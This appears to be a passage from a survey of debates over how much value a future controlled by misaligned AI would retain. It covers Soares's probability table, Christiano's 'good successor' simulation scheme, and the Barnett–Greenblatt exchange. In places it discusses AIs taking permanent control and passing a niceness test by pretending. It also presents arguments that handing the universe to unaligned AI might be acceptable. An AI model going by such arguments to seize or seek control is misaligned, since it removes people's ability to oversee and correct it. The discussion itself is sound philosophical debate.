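One reader complained that the first scenario was good by definition and the last one bad by definition. Bensinger, who appears to have written most of the replies to readers, largely agreed about the first. He thought the last one still left a real question, because misaligned AI could be bad to many different degrees. He used "misaligned" to mean that people failed to make the AI do exactly what they wanted, and that it then took permanent control and did something else, which might be quite similar or wildly different. He would call an AI aligned by default if it did just what people wanted without anyone steering it there.

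These definitions are stricter than the usual ones, because Soares's first scenario requires the AI to pursue what people would *ideally* want, not just what they do want. Another reader roughly halved the odds of a good outcome, out of worry that many groups might get aligned AI at once and follow short-sighted incentives to disaster. The near-certainty of Strong Utopia is weak evidence about how well a future with merely obedient AI would go. Bensinger's reading also excludes lucky accidents from the misaligned category, which makes that category look worse than Barnett's broader group of unaligned AIs would.

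### From aligned superintelligence to unaided humans

Soares expects the future to be much less valuable at each step from humans with aligned superintelligence to humans with ordinary minds, then to aliens, then to misaligned AI. He gives two reasons for the first drop. Humans can hold fewer than ten things in mind at once, while a superintelligence might attend to millions of complex thoughts and the relationships among them, so it could find ways to use the stars well that humans never would. Humans without superintelligence would also be easy to conquer.

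Soares put 50 percent on evolved aliens eventually conquering humans, 30 percent on conquest by AIs that aliens had built and lost control of, and 20 percent on humans keeping their part of the universe. The second column of the table averages those three futures, weighted by their probabilities, so it mostly describes what the conquerors would do.

Soares is much more optimistic about humans left alone. He gives them a 14 percent chance of Strong Utopia, 68 percent of Weak Utopia and only about 1 percent of Weak Dystopia. He thinks huge numbers of people working together could do much of what a superintelligence would do, but slowly. In his view, a good outcome depends on people being free to leave a failing society and live differently elsewhere. Without that freedom, humanity could fall into a bad state and stay there. He also expects the worst societies to spread less, since suppressing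 debate and new ideas tends to cripple technology too.

The argument for a threat from aliens rests on how early humans appeared. If life rarely evolves, we could have appeared at almost any time after the chemistry became suitable. If life evolves easily, expansionist civilizations will eventually claim everything, so new species must appear before then. Humans seem to have appeared fairly early, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became possible. Soares takes this as weak-to-moderate evidence that life evolves easily, and that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away.

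One reader found it inconsistent to expect humans to lose control of their AI while most aliens keep control of theirs. Soares guessed that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and said he had little argument for the figure beyond a sense that alignment is hard but not *that* hard. Some species might be smarter or better coordinated than we are, such as a hive mind, which wouldn't have to race against rivals. He would have guessed lower than a third if humans, the only example we have, didn't seem so determined to destroy themselves.

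Soares's second scenario rules out superintelligence forever, which is very different from delaying it. A reader suggested that humans would lose only a tiny share of the resources they could reach by waiting 500 years, and that the wait would be well worth it if AI is as dangerous as Soares thinks. Bensinger agreed.

### From humans to aliens, and why value might be fragile

Soares thinks a random alien species would probably make a much better universe than an empty one. But he guesses, without much confidence, that this universe would be orders of magnitude less valuable than one controlled by humans who never improved their minds. Greenblatt's guess is far more favorable to aliens, at 50 to 90 percent of the value of human control.

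Soares judges futures by what he calls cosmopolitan value, which welcomes minds and ways of life unlike our own and cares about their welfare. He argues that this is itself a human value, which other species may or may not share. One reader found it strange to expect humans to have broader sympathies than aliens. Soares imagines humans trading with intelligent ants that would love to kill us and lay eggs in our corpses, and refrain only because we are well defended. Humans could still wish the ants well, even if the ants felt no goodwill toward us.

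One can care about the ants without treating their goals as equal to every other goal. If the ants were about to exterminate a weaker species, Soares thinks a cosmopolitan should protect that species and not compromise with the ants' lack of compassion. He sees no neutral standard outside all minds that could settle such cases. Even the judgment that present human values are flawed has to come from something in human brains, such as a deeper value that people would endorse after reflection.

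Soares argues that cosmopolitan value is also fragile. Spelling it out would take many separate requirements about which minds should exist, how they should live and how they should treat each other, and a species with a different history would be unlikely to share them all. For example, it might care about its offspring and its art and still wipe out every young species it met.

A reader pointed out that many outcomes lie between losing 95 percent of the future's value and losing 5 percent. Bensinger replied that capturing even 1 percent would be an astonishing feat. He compared it to getting the first 999 digits of a 1,000-digit combination lock right, because anyone who could do that would probably get the last digit too. On this view, AIs would capture either almost all of the future's value or almost none of it.

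A crux between MIRI's view and Greenblatt's is whether a future that lacks some valuable things can still be worth much. Suppose a good future depends on ten things, and another mind has an independent 50 percent chance of caring about each. If missing any one of them ruins the rest, that mind has a 1 in 1,024 chance of creating a good future. If each adds a tenth of the value separately, it achieves half of the value on average. The lock comparison assumes something like the first case, but the essay supports it mainly with intuition and examples. An estimate such as 10 to 30 percent is easier to reach in the second case, though someone who accepts the first could reach it by thinking there is a 10 to 30 percent chance that an AI has almost exactly the right values.

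Soares also expects less from aliens because many of them may not be conscious. He thinks human consciousness is largely an accident of our evolutionary history, and that a species could develop advanced science without feeling anything. He gives odds of two or three to one against many advanced alien species being conscious, and about a one in four chance that his thinking on the subject contains a huge mistake.

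To argue that intelligence is possible without consciousness, Soares imagines a machine that acts at random and resets time unless the universe fills with paperclips. Its successful run would include factories and defenses and look like the work of a brilliant planner, though the machine never thinks. One reader replied that the resets would most likely end when something like a falling anvil broke the machine. An unbreakable machine would still support Soares's point that reaching a very unlikely result doesn't logically require feeling anything. But it wouldn't show that minds that get results by reasoning, as aliens and AIs would have to, would lack consciousness.

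Soares also warns against inferring inner experience from familiar behavior. Even if people always silently said "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing, a dog's sneeze wouldn't be evidence that dogs do the same, because the sneeze can be explained without it. A reader who found much of this persuasive still thought it more likely than not that many mammals are conscious, and considered pain one of the simplest experiences and one of the most likely to evolve repeatedly. If so, conscious aliens would probably be common. Soares has a partial theory of consciousness but doesn't set it out, and he admits he would need to do so to argue for his probabilities. As a result, nobody else can check the reasoning behind a large part of the table.

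Soares isn't sure that consciousness is the right test of value. He thinks people might decide after reflection that they care about unconscious aliens that have a rich history and a very strange culture and are interesting to talk to.

### From aliens to misaligned AI

Soares expects misaligned AI to create a less valuable future than aliens would, because evolution shaped both aliens and us. Evolution selects for genes that spread, but animals don't pursue that goal as such. They have drives that helped their ancestors, which in humans include love of children, friendship and fairness. Soares calls such drives the "shatterings" of evolution's target. AI training would leave fragments of its target too, but developers in a race select for whatever makes an AI smart soonest, and he expects those fragments to have much less in common with what we value.

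Soares thinks human concern for strangers may have needed an unusual combination of conditions. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families. They couldn't calculate how much each act of kindness would help their genes, so they were kind to more people than was genetically useful. Natural selection then didn't have time to narrow their sympathies again. He adds that aliens are more likely than AIs to have brains that grow from a compact genome and to have passed through social bottlenecks. He doesn't estimate how much each of these differences matters.

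He thinks it wouldn't help much to copy evolution by putting many AIs together in a pen and rewarding the ones that multiplied. He expects the result would still kill everyone, and its values would be almost no closer to a typical alien's, because AI is built very differently from a brain and the developers would get many details of the pen wrong. Christiano is more hopeful that some unaligned AIs would make good successors.

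Soares's view of AI consciousness widens the gap further. He is 90 percent sure that if people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious. He stresses that the remaining 10 percent mostly reflects doubt about his theory, not a belief that one AI in ten would be conscious. The misaligned column also gives Conscious Meh 10 percent, though he doesn't say that he derived one figure from the other. If consciousness turned out to be very common, he says he could imagine more cases in which misaligned AI leads to good outcomes.

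### Why the worst outcome gets almost no weight

Soares gives Strong Dystopia a probability of less than 0.5% in every scenario, because it requires something powerful to pursue the opposite of what humans value. An AI that cares about a certain molecular pattern has no more reason to aim at the worst possible suffering than at paradise. Even an alien species whose rule would be worse than empty space would usually want something very different from the exact opposite of what we want.

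A mind that shares some of our concerns is more likely to produce either extreme, because it has to care about experiences before it will work hard to make them wonderful or terrible. Soares therefore expects both the best and the worst non-human outcomes to come from conscious aliens. He grants that random aliens could for this reason turn out worse on average than random AIs, but guesses that shared concerns help more than they hurt.

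This reasoning covers what an AI would want for its own sake, but an AI indifferent to suffering could still gain by threatening to create it, as Greenblatt's critic feared. Soares expects advanced civilizations to get more from trade than from war, but that doesn't rule out threats between agents who can only predict each other.

Weak Dystopia covers everything from slightly worse than nothing to just short of the worst possible outcome. One reader was surprised that Soares gave it almost no probability under misaligned AI, and posted a different distribution: 10 percent Conscious Meh, 60 percent Unconscious Meh and 30 percent Weak Dystopia. Before adjusting for other people's opinions, the reader would have split the probability about evenly between Unconscious Meh and Weak Dystopia.

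The reader worried that developers train AIs toward targets that involve humans but don't capture what humans value, such as predicting human behavior. An AI that pushed such a target to its limit would probably destroy the target's resemblance to our values, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. For instance, it might fill space with human-like minds whose lives are predictable and miserable.

Bensinger replied that a functioning conscious mind is a very complicated thing to end up wanting. He argued that far more unconscious arrangements of matter than conscious ones are somehow related to human prediction, so an AI trained to predict humans would probably end up wanting an unconscious one. He added that an AI that wanted only paperclips would also be excellent at predicting humans if it had the information. He also doubted that developers would rely on such training all the way to superintelligence.

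Bensinger's reply works better against the idea that AIs would *want* to create suffering minds than against Sotala and Gloor's worry that AIs would create them as tools.

### Turning the odds into a fraction

The table can't give a retained fraction until someone decides how much each outcome is worth. If empty space is worth 0, the future with aligned superintelligence is worth about 1, and the small chances marked "~0" count for nothing, the retained fraction for misaligned AI is

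0.1 × (value of Conscious Meh) + 0.9 × (value of Unconscious Meh).

Three judges, Elif, Farid and Gita, could accept all of Soares's odds and still disagree enormously. Elif thinks value levels off, so a universe of fairly happy people would achieve more than half of the possible value. Farid thinks the best futures would be about a thousand times better than that universe. Gita agrees with Elif, except that she sees some value in complex activity without consciousness. The first six rows of the table give the values they choose, and the last three give the results.

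| | Elif | Farid | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak Utopia | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Pretty Good | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Conscious Meh | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| Unconscious Meh | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weak Dystopia | −0.3 | −0.001 | −0.3 |
| *Humans without superintelligence* | 33% | 5% | 42% |
| *Random alien species* | 33% | 1% | 38% |
| *Misaligned AI* | 3% | 0.001% | 21% |

The fraction for misaligned AI varies about 20,000-fold among the three judges, even though they agree about what the AI would do. All three rank misaligned AI last. Elif ranks aliens equal to humans without superintelligence, because those humans face an 80 percent chance of conquest. If nobody conquered them, she would value their future at about 79 percent.

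If the other reader's odds are right, Elif's figure for misaligned AI falls to −6 percent (0.1 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.06) and Gita's falls to 6 percent.

Both Meh outcomes are defined as worse than a universe of fairly happy people, so the fraction for misaligned AI can't exceed that universe's share of the best possible value. A spreadsheet with an alternative version of the questions reserves Weak Utopia for futures equivalent to lives more than 100 times as good as current human lives, which puts a universe of current human lives below 1 percent of the best. With those cut-offs, Soares's odds imply a fraction under 1 percent, far below Greenblatt's 10 to 30 percent.

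The chances Soares rounded to zero could matter more than the ones he reported. A 0.4 percent chance of Strong Utopia would add 0.4 percentage points to every judge's total, which is 400 times Farid's original figure. A 0.4 percent chance of Strong Dystopia would subtract 2 percentage points if the worst use of resources is five times as bad as the best is good, as Greenblatt guessed. Soares probably thinks both chances are much smaller, but for anyone who values the extremes as Farid does, the total depends on how much smaller.

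### What readers thought "value" meant

Some readers found the questions hard to answer for the same reason. One began filling in probabilities but stopped, unsure whether to use personal values, the average of everyone's values, or humanity's idealized values. This reader complained that people had to guess humanity's idealized values before they could guess how closely a future would match them.

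Bensinger told readers to use their own idea of what makes things better or worse. His is close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition," roughly the idealized values of humanity as a whole. He would start with every human weighted equally. He predicted that starting from his brain alone would give the same final answers, partly because he would choose to take everyone else's wishes into account.

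If Bensinger is right about that, it matters little whose values people use, and a future with humans in general in charge would be almost as valuable to him as one with himself in charge. Greenblatt thought a future with humans in general in charge would be worth about a third less to him than one with himself in charge.

Another reader worried that the people who programmed a superintelligence might be selfish. Bensinger replied that satisfying the selfish wishes of everyone alive would take less than a hundredth of one galaxy, and that selfishness couldn't explain wasting the rest. This is a reasonable answer about greed, but it doesn't address people who hold firm and mistaken ideas about what distant galaxies are for.

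One reader's probabilities depended almost entirely on how value grows with resources. Assuming total utilitarianism is right and value has no upper limit, the reader gave less than a 1 percent chance that any of the scenarios, including the one with aligned superintelligence, would achieve 95 percent of the potential. Assuming instead that value levels off so early that 10²⁰ barely conscious humans on heroin for a million years would supply 95 percent of all possible value, the reader gave more than a 10 percent chance of Strong Utopia even with the superintelligence people would build by default. The reader took both views of value seriously and expected to agree much more closely with Soares about what would physically happen.

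### The 2025 restatement

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky argued to a wider audience against building superintelligence. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page in the book's online supplement, answers people who think AIs deserve to pursue their own preferences or that a smarter species should replace us. Soares and Yudkowsky say they do care about other entities, but they don't expect AIs to fulfill these broad cosmopolitan values, and they regard this as "a great tragedy." They add that most people don't raise such objections and simply don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them and their families.

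According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book also discusses whether replacement by something smarter would be a meaningful end for humanity, and whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that it ought to help everyone flourish. The supplement repeats the 2022 judgment without odds, so the nine-to-one split between Unconscious and Conscious Meh still appears to be Soares's most exact statement of it.

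## Arguments that some unaligned AIs would do about as well

Soares puts almost all unaligned AIs in one low-value group, but Paul Christiano had argued in 2018, in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, that the group is more mixed. He wrote that people might be glad to see AIs spread through the universe and achieve their goals, either because the AIs are aligned or because they have different goals that are worth achieving anyway. If forced to guess, he would say the second possibility recovers 25 percent of the expected value that humanity loses by building unaligned AI. He thought further thought could move the figure down to 0 percent or up to more than 90 percent.

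Christiano's 25 percent looks much like Greenblatt's later 10 to 30 percent, but it has two possible readings. It could be the average value of the unaligned AIs people would build without considering which ones deserve control of the universe. It could also be the value people would preserve by working that out and building one that does, in which case AIs built without that care are worth less than 25 percent. Christiano described the idea as a plausible plan B if alignment turns out to be too hard, which slightly favors the second reading.

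An average of 25 percent could also mean, for example, that 25 unaligned AIs in 100 would do nearly as well as an aligned one and the other 75 would achieve nothing. Christiano spent most of his essay on what might put an AI in the better group.

### Children, corporations and sympathy

Christiano used his example of an automated PepsiCo to counter the picture of AIs as children, though he thought neither comparison was accurate. A PepsiCo that filled the galaxies with its own version of profit might conceivably create something valuable, but that is far from obvious. It is also not obvious that people would avoid building an AI like a corporation, since corporations do useful work.

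A participant in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, writing partly with GPT-4 in *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, lists some ways in which comparisons of AIs to children and corporations fail. Children share their parents' biology and much of their experience, which gives them some empathy from the start, and nobody can copy a child a million times. Corporations have no feelings, while AIs might, and states can force corporations to obey the law but could not force an AI that had already taken over.

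Christiano also distinguished whether an AI is a moral patient, meaning a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, from whether it wants good things. People often confuse these questions. A conscious AI might suffer if people mistreated it and still want to turn every galaxy into something worthless, while an AI with no feelings might want to fill the galaxies with happy people. What an AI wants is far more important for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient, because its wants determine what happens to all the other matter and energy.

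Christiano worried that compassionate people would argue for treating AIs well and, without noticing, also for letting them do as they please. Developers will be able to make AIs that are very good at winning sympathy, so a PepsiCo-like AI might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted its goodness might look like a monster. He acknowledged the opposite danger, that people will be terrible to AIs that deserve better. He proposed studying what the AIs are like and treating them kindly while that remains uncertain, without giving them control of the universe as a kindness.

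### What counts as a good successor

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of aligned AI. A reader's summary, that he would hand over the universe to such an AI sooner than run a 10 percent risk of extinction, is therefore accurate. This is the same kind of gamble that Moorhouse and MacAskill use, so it gives a fraction directly:

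value of a good successor ≥ 0.9 × (value of aligned AI) + 0.1 × (value of extinction).

If extinction counts as zero, a good successor is worth at least 0.9 of the aligned future. The threshold is slightly higher if an empty universe counts as zero and extinction has some value because aliens might use the space we left behind. For example, if aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 25, the successor must be worth at least 92.5.

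Christiano chose the 0.9 threshold himself, so it is not evidence of how many AIs would pass it. He thought that if any unaligned AIs are good successors, then probably lots are, and that finding the boundary between those that are and those that aren't is an important problem. He gave two arguments that at least some are, one from ordinary morality and one that he warned readers was pretty crazy.

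### The golden rule and the simulated civilization

The ordinary argument starts from the golden rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. Christiano finds it compelling even when the others could never repay him. He feels similarly about aliens, and would hesitate to let Earth ruin the people of Alpha Centauri for much the same reasons he wouldn't want one country to ruin another. We might be in a similar position with an unaligned AI. We hold all the power because we got here first, and if we refuse to build such an AI, we might go extinct or end up with one that nobody likes. A "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand control to something utterly alien.

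Christiano would find this argument extremely persuasive if the AI came from the same range of possible civilizations that we came from, because we would have no more reason to prefer ourselves than they would have to prefer themselves. In reality an AI would differ from us in many ways, and he found the situation very confusing. In his second argument, he removes most of those differences by imagining an AI that does come from something like the same range.

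Christiano's plan begins with a simulation of the Earth. Its makers restart the simulation until evolution produces a civilization nearly as advanced as ours, then show its people the real world and give them control of it. The simulated people count as an unaligned AI because they run on computers and have goals of their own. When a reader asked how a less advanced civilization could be more powerful than ours, Christiano answered that its people might live 1,000 times faster than we do and would soon overtake us. He added that ecological collapse couldn't hurt them directly, and that they would have an easier time aligning their own AIs because those AIs wouldn't think much faster than they did.

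If every civilization in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and receive another. Christiano thinks that would be much better for everyone than a 10 percent chance of extinction. But a selfish civilization could keep its own world and accept someone else's too, so the exchange would move resources from nice civilizations to mean ones. His solution is to test the simulated people before letting them out, and to give them our world only if they would, in our position, give theirs to a simulated civilization instead of risking extinction.

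The tests wouldn't need to simulate a whole planet. Christiano thought that simulating at most 100,000 people at a time would be enough to predict what the modern world would do, if the simulations focused on the individuals and groups whose decisions matter. If only one civilization in ten passed, the testers would have to run about ten times as many simulations.

Even a fairly selfish civilization has a reason to be nice in this scheme, because it can't be sure it isn't the one being tested. Suppose it cares only about its own survival. In the real world, it has a 90 percent chance of surviving if it refuses to hand over and no chance if it hands over. In a test, it has no chance if it refuses, but handing over gets it out. Handing over is then the better choice whenever the chance of being in a test is above about 47 percent, since 0.47 is roughly 0.9 × 0.53. Christiano said that a civilization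 has little reason to think it's on the outside. But the argument fails if a civilization can pass the test by pretending to be nice, a worry that the participant in the AI Safety Camp raised.

Christiano also asked how much the details of a civilization matter. He considered whether life from the simulated planets would be worth less if the planets were 10 percent smaller than real ones, if the makers nudged chance events to help life along, or if they ran a smaller population for more generations. His weak intuition was that none of this makes a big moral difference. Bensinger's comparison with a combination lock suggests that small differences can matter a lot, at least for minds that differ from us in what they value. Both could be right, because Christiano's examples mostly change a civilization's circumstances and leave intact the kind of process that produced its values.

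Several readers doubted that the test could work. One pointed out that handing our world to a civilization that would hand its own to just anyone is as bad as handing ours to just anyone. The civilization we choose must therefore check that its successor is nice, that successor must check its own successor, and so on. The reader described this as a network in which each civilization passes control to others with certain probabilities until one aligns its AI, goes extinct or otherwise stops passing control on.

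A small example shows how much the checking matters. Suppose each nice civilization has a 27 percent chance of aligning its own AI, a 3 percent chance of going extinct and a 70 percent chance of handing over to another nice civilization. The chain of handovers then ends in aligned AI 90 percent of the time (27 ÷ (27 + 3) = 0.9), which just meets Christiano's threshold. If one handover in ten mistakenly goes to a civilization that wastes everything, the figure drops to about 73 percent (27 ÷ (27 + 3 + 7)).

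The same reader thought that predicting alien politics well enough might be about as hard as alignment itself. A simulation must also use less computing power than the world that contains it, so perfect simulations could only pass control to smaller civilizations. Christiano thought one could rerun the aliens' history under many conditions and show them fake results of resource-intensive experiments, since simulating a person who believes a result takes little more computing power than simulating the person. He agreed that creating the aliens in the first place "sounds incredibly difficult." Rerunning evolution would also create enormous numbers of animals, and probably people, that suffer.

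Christiano called the plan implausible and insane, and used it only to show that a good successor is possible. A figure of 0.9 or more therefore applies to AIs chosen because they would treat us as we would treat them, and nobody is about to build AIs this way. It is weak evidence about the value of AIs trained on human text and then on rewards.

### Is a good successor aligned in all but name?

One reader thought the argument was circular. The reader suggested that anyone happy to hand the universe to a simulated civilization would be so because they expect its values to be fairly close to their own. In that case, the unaligned AIs with moral value are just the aligned ones, whether they were aligned by deliberate design or by lucky evolution.

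Another reader initially had the same reaction, then noticed that Christiano defines "aligned" narrowly. On his definition, an AI that buys you apples because it thinks you like them is aligned even if you prefer oranges, since it's trying to do what you want. The first reader replied that we should then care about whether an AI brings about what is actually good by our values, and that its intentions matter only as evidence of that.

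The objection is right about where the value comes from, but the distinction is still useful. Unlike an aligned AI, a simulated civilization isn't trying to do what anyone on Earth wants, and it wouldn't let us change our minds after the handover. Someone who gives up on making an AI obey might also still be able to make one that is decent. The objection mainly limits what the 0.9 estimate shows. If good successors are good because their values are close to ours, they are evidence that nearly aligned AIs would do nearly as well as aligned ones, and few of the people who give low fractions would deny that.

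An AI might want lots of some object for its own reasons, and those objects might happen to be conscious and have valuable experiences. Christiano thought this would probably not produce a morally relevant amount of value, because nobody would be trying to make the experiences good. He held that an AI's preferences matter far more than its feelings, a view that bears directly on Barnett's later argument.

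Some of the value Christiano had in mind may come from aligned AI gaining control somewhere else, through an exchange like the one above. A reader distinguished successors whose takeover leads to this from successors that do good things here. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the first kind, though he found the line between them blurry. Anyone who rejects the reasoning behind such exchanges, which resembles acausal trade, should put less weight on the simulation argument than he did.

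One reader in the discussion took the extreme position that even a paperclip maximizer wouldn't be so bad. Human civilization would have left a permanent mark on the universe, and our descendants in a million years may have values that would seem just as ridiculous to us. This reader valued a flourishing paperclip maximizer less than whatever our descendants become, "but not by much." Another reader replied that descendants can look strange while pursuing the same things we do, just as modern houses would baffle a cave dweller but give better shelter. Christiano thought the disagreement was about quantity. If paperclips were halfway between extinction and flourishing, avoiding them would still be nearly as important. The first reader answered that they might be 99 percent of the way to flourishing.

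### Why Christiano would still wait

Christiano thought people should strongly prefer aligned AI even if they knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor. With aligned AI, people could think for as long as they liked and still decide to hand over later, whereas a mistaken handover can't be undone.

Five years later he gave a similar answer to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023). He said that even in 100 years he probably wouldn't be happy to discard humans and start afresh with machines. He would want people to spend longer than that talking, raising children and getting used to the technology. He wanted to separate AI development, which will probably take years, from choosing a successor, which he thought naturally takes generations. He said people shouldn't build an AI if the only way to cope with it is to be ready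 to give it the world. He also didn't want a single AI company to make that choice.

A person could be this cautious and still think that a good successor would achieve, say, 95 percent of the value that aligned AI would. They might refuse to hand over control only because they don't yet know which AIs are good successors.

### Barnett's two routes to a higher total

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) argues that the AIs people are likely to build anyway might do about as well as aligned ones by the standard of total utilitarianism, whereas Christiano's case relied on unusual AIs. Barnett writes that his sympathy for these AIs comes from thinking about what companies would build even if they failed to solve some technical problems, not from picturing the AIs as children.

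Hedonistic utilitarians think welfare consists of good experiences, so only conscious beings count, while preference utilitarians think it consists of beings getting what they want. On either view, it doesn't matter in itself whether an AI wants what humans want. Barnett therefore asked how alignment could increase total welfare and found two ways.

On the first route, aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones, so alignment leads to a universe with conscious beings instead of one without them. Barnett suspected that many people believe this because they imagine the unaligned AI as a paperclip maximizer. He based this partly on his own Twitter poll, but he gave no figures for it, and a poll of one person's followers would be weak evidence even with them.

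He compared his contented paperclip makers to people who want a luxury wristwatch. That wish seems to him no worthier than wanting a paperclip, but getting the watch still pleases them. He also thought consciousness probably isn't rare. Humans and octopuses are both widely considered conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness seems to have evolved at least twice. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind handles information and don't require a brain made of cells. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of information when it makes that information available to many of its parts at once.

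An AI that doesn't share our preferences will have learned from much the same human data as one that does. Barnett saw no particular reason why alignment work would determine whether an AI feels anything.

A reader who broadly agreed with Barnett explained why the argument is weaker against Soares than against people who think consciousness needs deliberate design. Soares sees intelligence as the ability to steer toward goals, and joy, curiosity and consciousness as separate things that humans happen to have. Someone with this view can accept that consciousness evolved twice and still see no reason for a machine built to reach goals to have it.

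Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a more specific reason that AIs might not feel pleasure and pain. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain at the same time, and pleasure and pain may be how evolution handled this. In most AI training, a separate process adjusts the network after it has acted, and the network never receives the reward as something it could feel. Shah gave about a 20 percent chance that something like this explanation is right and called the number very made-up.

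Consciousness also isn't enough to make a future good. In the discussion of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a commenter suggested that a future with vast numbers of conscious unaligned AIs could plausibly be wonderful, but another had pointed out that conscious beings may do bad things, including to each other. A reader of Barnett's essay was less worried about misalignment than about the possibility that AIs would spend far more of their time producing things than enjoying them, and he noted that fear and stress could be useful to a clever worker.

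On Barnett's second route, aligned AIs would be more likely to want a universe full of happy beings, because some humans want one and aligned AIs would share their wishes. He found this more plausible but still weak, because few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, most people who create conscious creatures do it for reasons other than the creatures' happiness, such as food. Most people would also rather preserve wilderness than replace it with data centers running enormous numbers of happy minds, though a utilitarian might prefer the data centers. Birth rates are falling, and no government has considered the drastic measures that a strict total utilitarian might recommend to raise them.

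An unaligned AI could share the human concept of welfare without sharing all these competing concerns. Barnett therefore thought it might be more utilitarian than humans, which he considered a low bar.

He also expected aligned AI to serve people's ordinary wants much more than their moral views, since people mostly want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. Whether the AIs that met those wants were conscious would then depend on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, and those costs would be about the same whoever the customers were.

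### What Barnett concluded

Because of these arguments, Barnett calls the value of alignment work very uncertain and plausibly about neutral from a total utilitarian view. He sees no strong reason to think alignment is more likely to be good than bad by that standard, or the reverse, but he doesn't conclude that the two futures would be equally good.

Alignment is clearly valuable from a view that favors the people alive now, but Barnett thought that on that view delaying AI probably does more harm than good unless AI poses at least a one-in-three chance of human extinction or something about as bad. He took the figure from the economist Chad Jones, who modeled how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for AI-driven growth. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the acceptable risk in Jones's model is about one in three. If the benefits of wealth level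 off sooner, the acceptable risk is much lower, because even infinite income adds little. It is large again if AI also saves lives, because longer lives don't lose their appeal the way extra money does.

A reader thought that total utilitarians should support alignment anyway, much as Christiano had argued, because people could still hand over to AIs later if the AIs turned out to be worthy heirs. Barnett replied that this favors the values of the human species. People alive today will die and be replaced by new people with different values, so in his view we are choosing between kinds of replacement. Greenblatt added that keeping an option open is valuable only if whoever holds it is likely to use it well.

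### Ordinary consumption and deliberate good

Greenblatt thought Barnett's essay mostly missed the point, though he said his comment was quick and messy and that he might be biased because he works on the problem. His main claim was that nearly all the value in a good future would come from people trying to create value, rather than as a by-product of the economy. Computation devoted to making the best possible experiences could hold vastly more value than the same amount of computation used for work.

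To see how much that difference matters, suppose humans spend 99 percent of their computation on ordinary consumption and 1 percent on deliberate good, while unaligned AIs spend all of theirs on consumption that is just as valuable as ours. The table shows the value of the AI future as a share of the value of the human one.

| How much more value deliberate good creates per unit of computation | Share that the AI future keeps |
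|---|---|
| 2 times | 99% |
| 100 times | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 9% |

Greenblatt expected much more than 1 percent to be spent deliberately on doing good, partly because, as he told Neyman, status goods seem unlikely to use up galaxies. If 10 percent of wealth belonged to people who care about using resources on a large scale, they could buy most of the computation cheaply while everyone else bid for land on Earth or the prettiest stars. He also thought people would change too much over millions of years for their present behavior to be a good guide.

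Barnett replied that Greenblatt's distinction was misplaced, because economic consumption includes everything people buy to satisfy their preferences, including happiness. He argued that an extremely intense good experience someone creates for themselves for selfish reasons should count as much for a utilitarian as the same experience created out of kindness. An AI that made itself blissful would therefore add as much value as one that made another AI blissful. He saw no reason why altruism would produce more intense experiences than selfishness.

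Greenblatt replied that ten billion people who care only about their own pleasure will have few reasons to create anyone else, and that ten billion minds are very few compared with the number the cosmic endowment could support. Barnett thought this helped his case, because if alignment makes a small human population very rich, a far larger population of poorer AIs could contain more welfare. Greenblatt considered both amounts negligible next to what deliberate efforts to do good could achieve. He also doubted that AIs would want pleasant experiences for themselves, since current training seems more likely to give them preferences about outcomes in the world.

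Barnett asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to create good lives on purpose. Greenblatt replied that he expected thoughtful humans to end up closer to his own values than AIs would, and that training would probably leave AIs with messy, specific values that might omit things he cares about. He also said that selfishness affects both futures about equally, so it mostly cancels out of the comparison.

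Barnett's point about selfish pleasure is sound, and it shows that "altruism" is the wrong test. But it doesn't answer the point about density, because no one will create the most valuable experiences in large numbers unless someone wants them, for themselves or for others. If unaligned AIs want such experiences for themselves, Barnett could be right that their future would do about as well, but Greenblatt's low figure looks more reasonable if they want only outcomes in the world.

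In this discussion, Greenblatt also guessed that, compared with a future that followed his own idealized values, control by other humans would reduce the value by a factor of 5 to 20, and control by unaligned AI would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 100. That leaves 5 to 20 percent of the value under human control and 1 to 5 percent under unaligned AI. If the optimistic ends of the two ranges go together, and likewise the pessimistic ends, the AI future is worth 20 to 25 percent of the human one, which is within the 10 to 30 percent he gave in 2023. His figure for human control is also much closer to his 2025 estimate of 10 to 20 percent than to the two thirds he seems to have given Neyman, which supports his recollection that his view of human control hadn't changed very much.

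He thought that if he shared Barnett's view of how people would use their resources, he would campaign for humanity to hand most of them to an AI successor with broadly reasonable morals, since both futures would waste so much. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues for something similar, handing decisions to AIs that pursue what is good. Its reasoning is that the future is likely to fall far short of its potential by default, and a handover only needs to do better than that. Humans could also keep the region of space around Earth for their present values and let AIs use the distant parts to create as much value as possible. People would have deliberately chosen these AIs as successors, so the proposal doesn't support AIs that seize power.

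### Shah's lottery of values

Shah found it "pretty wild" to think that AIs with unknown values would serve total utilitarianism better than humans, some of whom are known to be total utilitarians. In his toy model, a million possible sets of values fit humans' general moral concepts. Humans hold 1,000 of these, including Shah's, and give each equal weight, so aligned AI devotes 1/1,000 of its effort to Shah's values.

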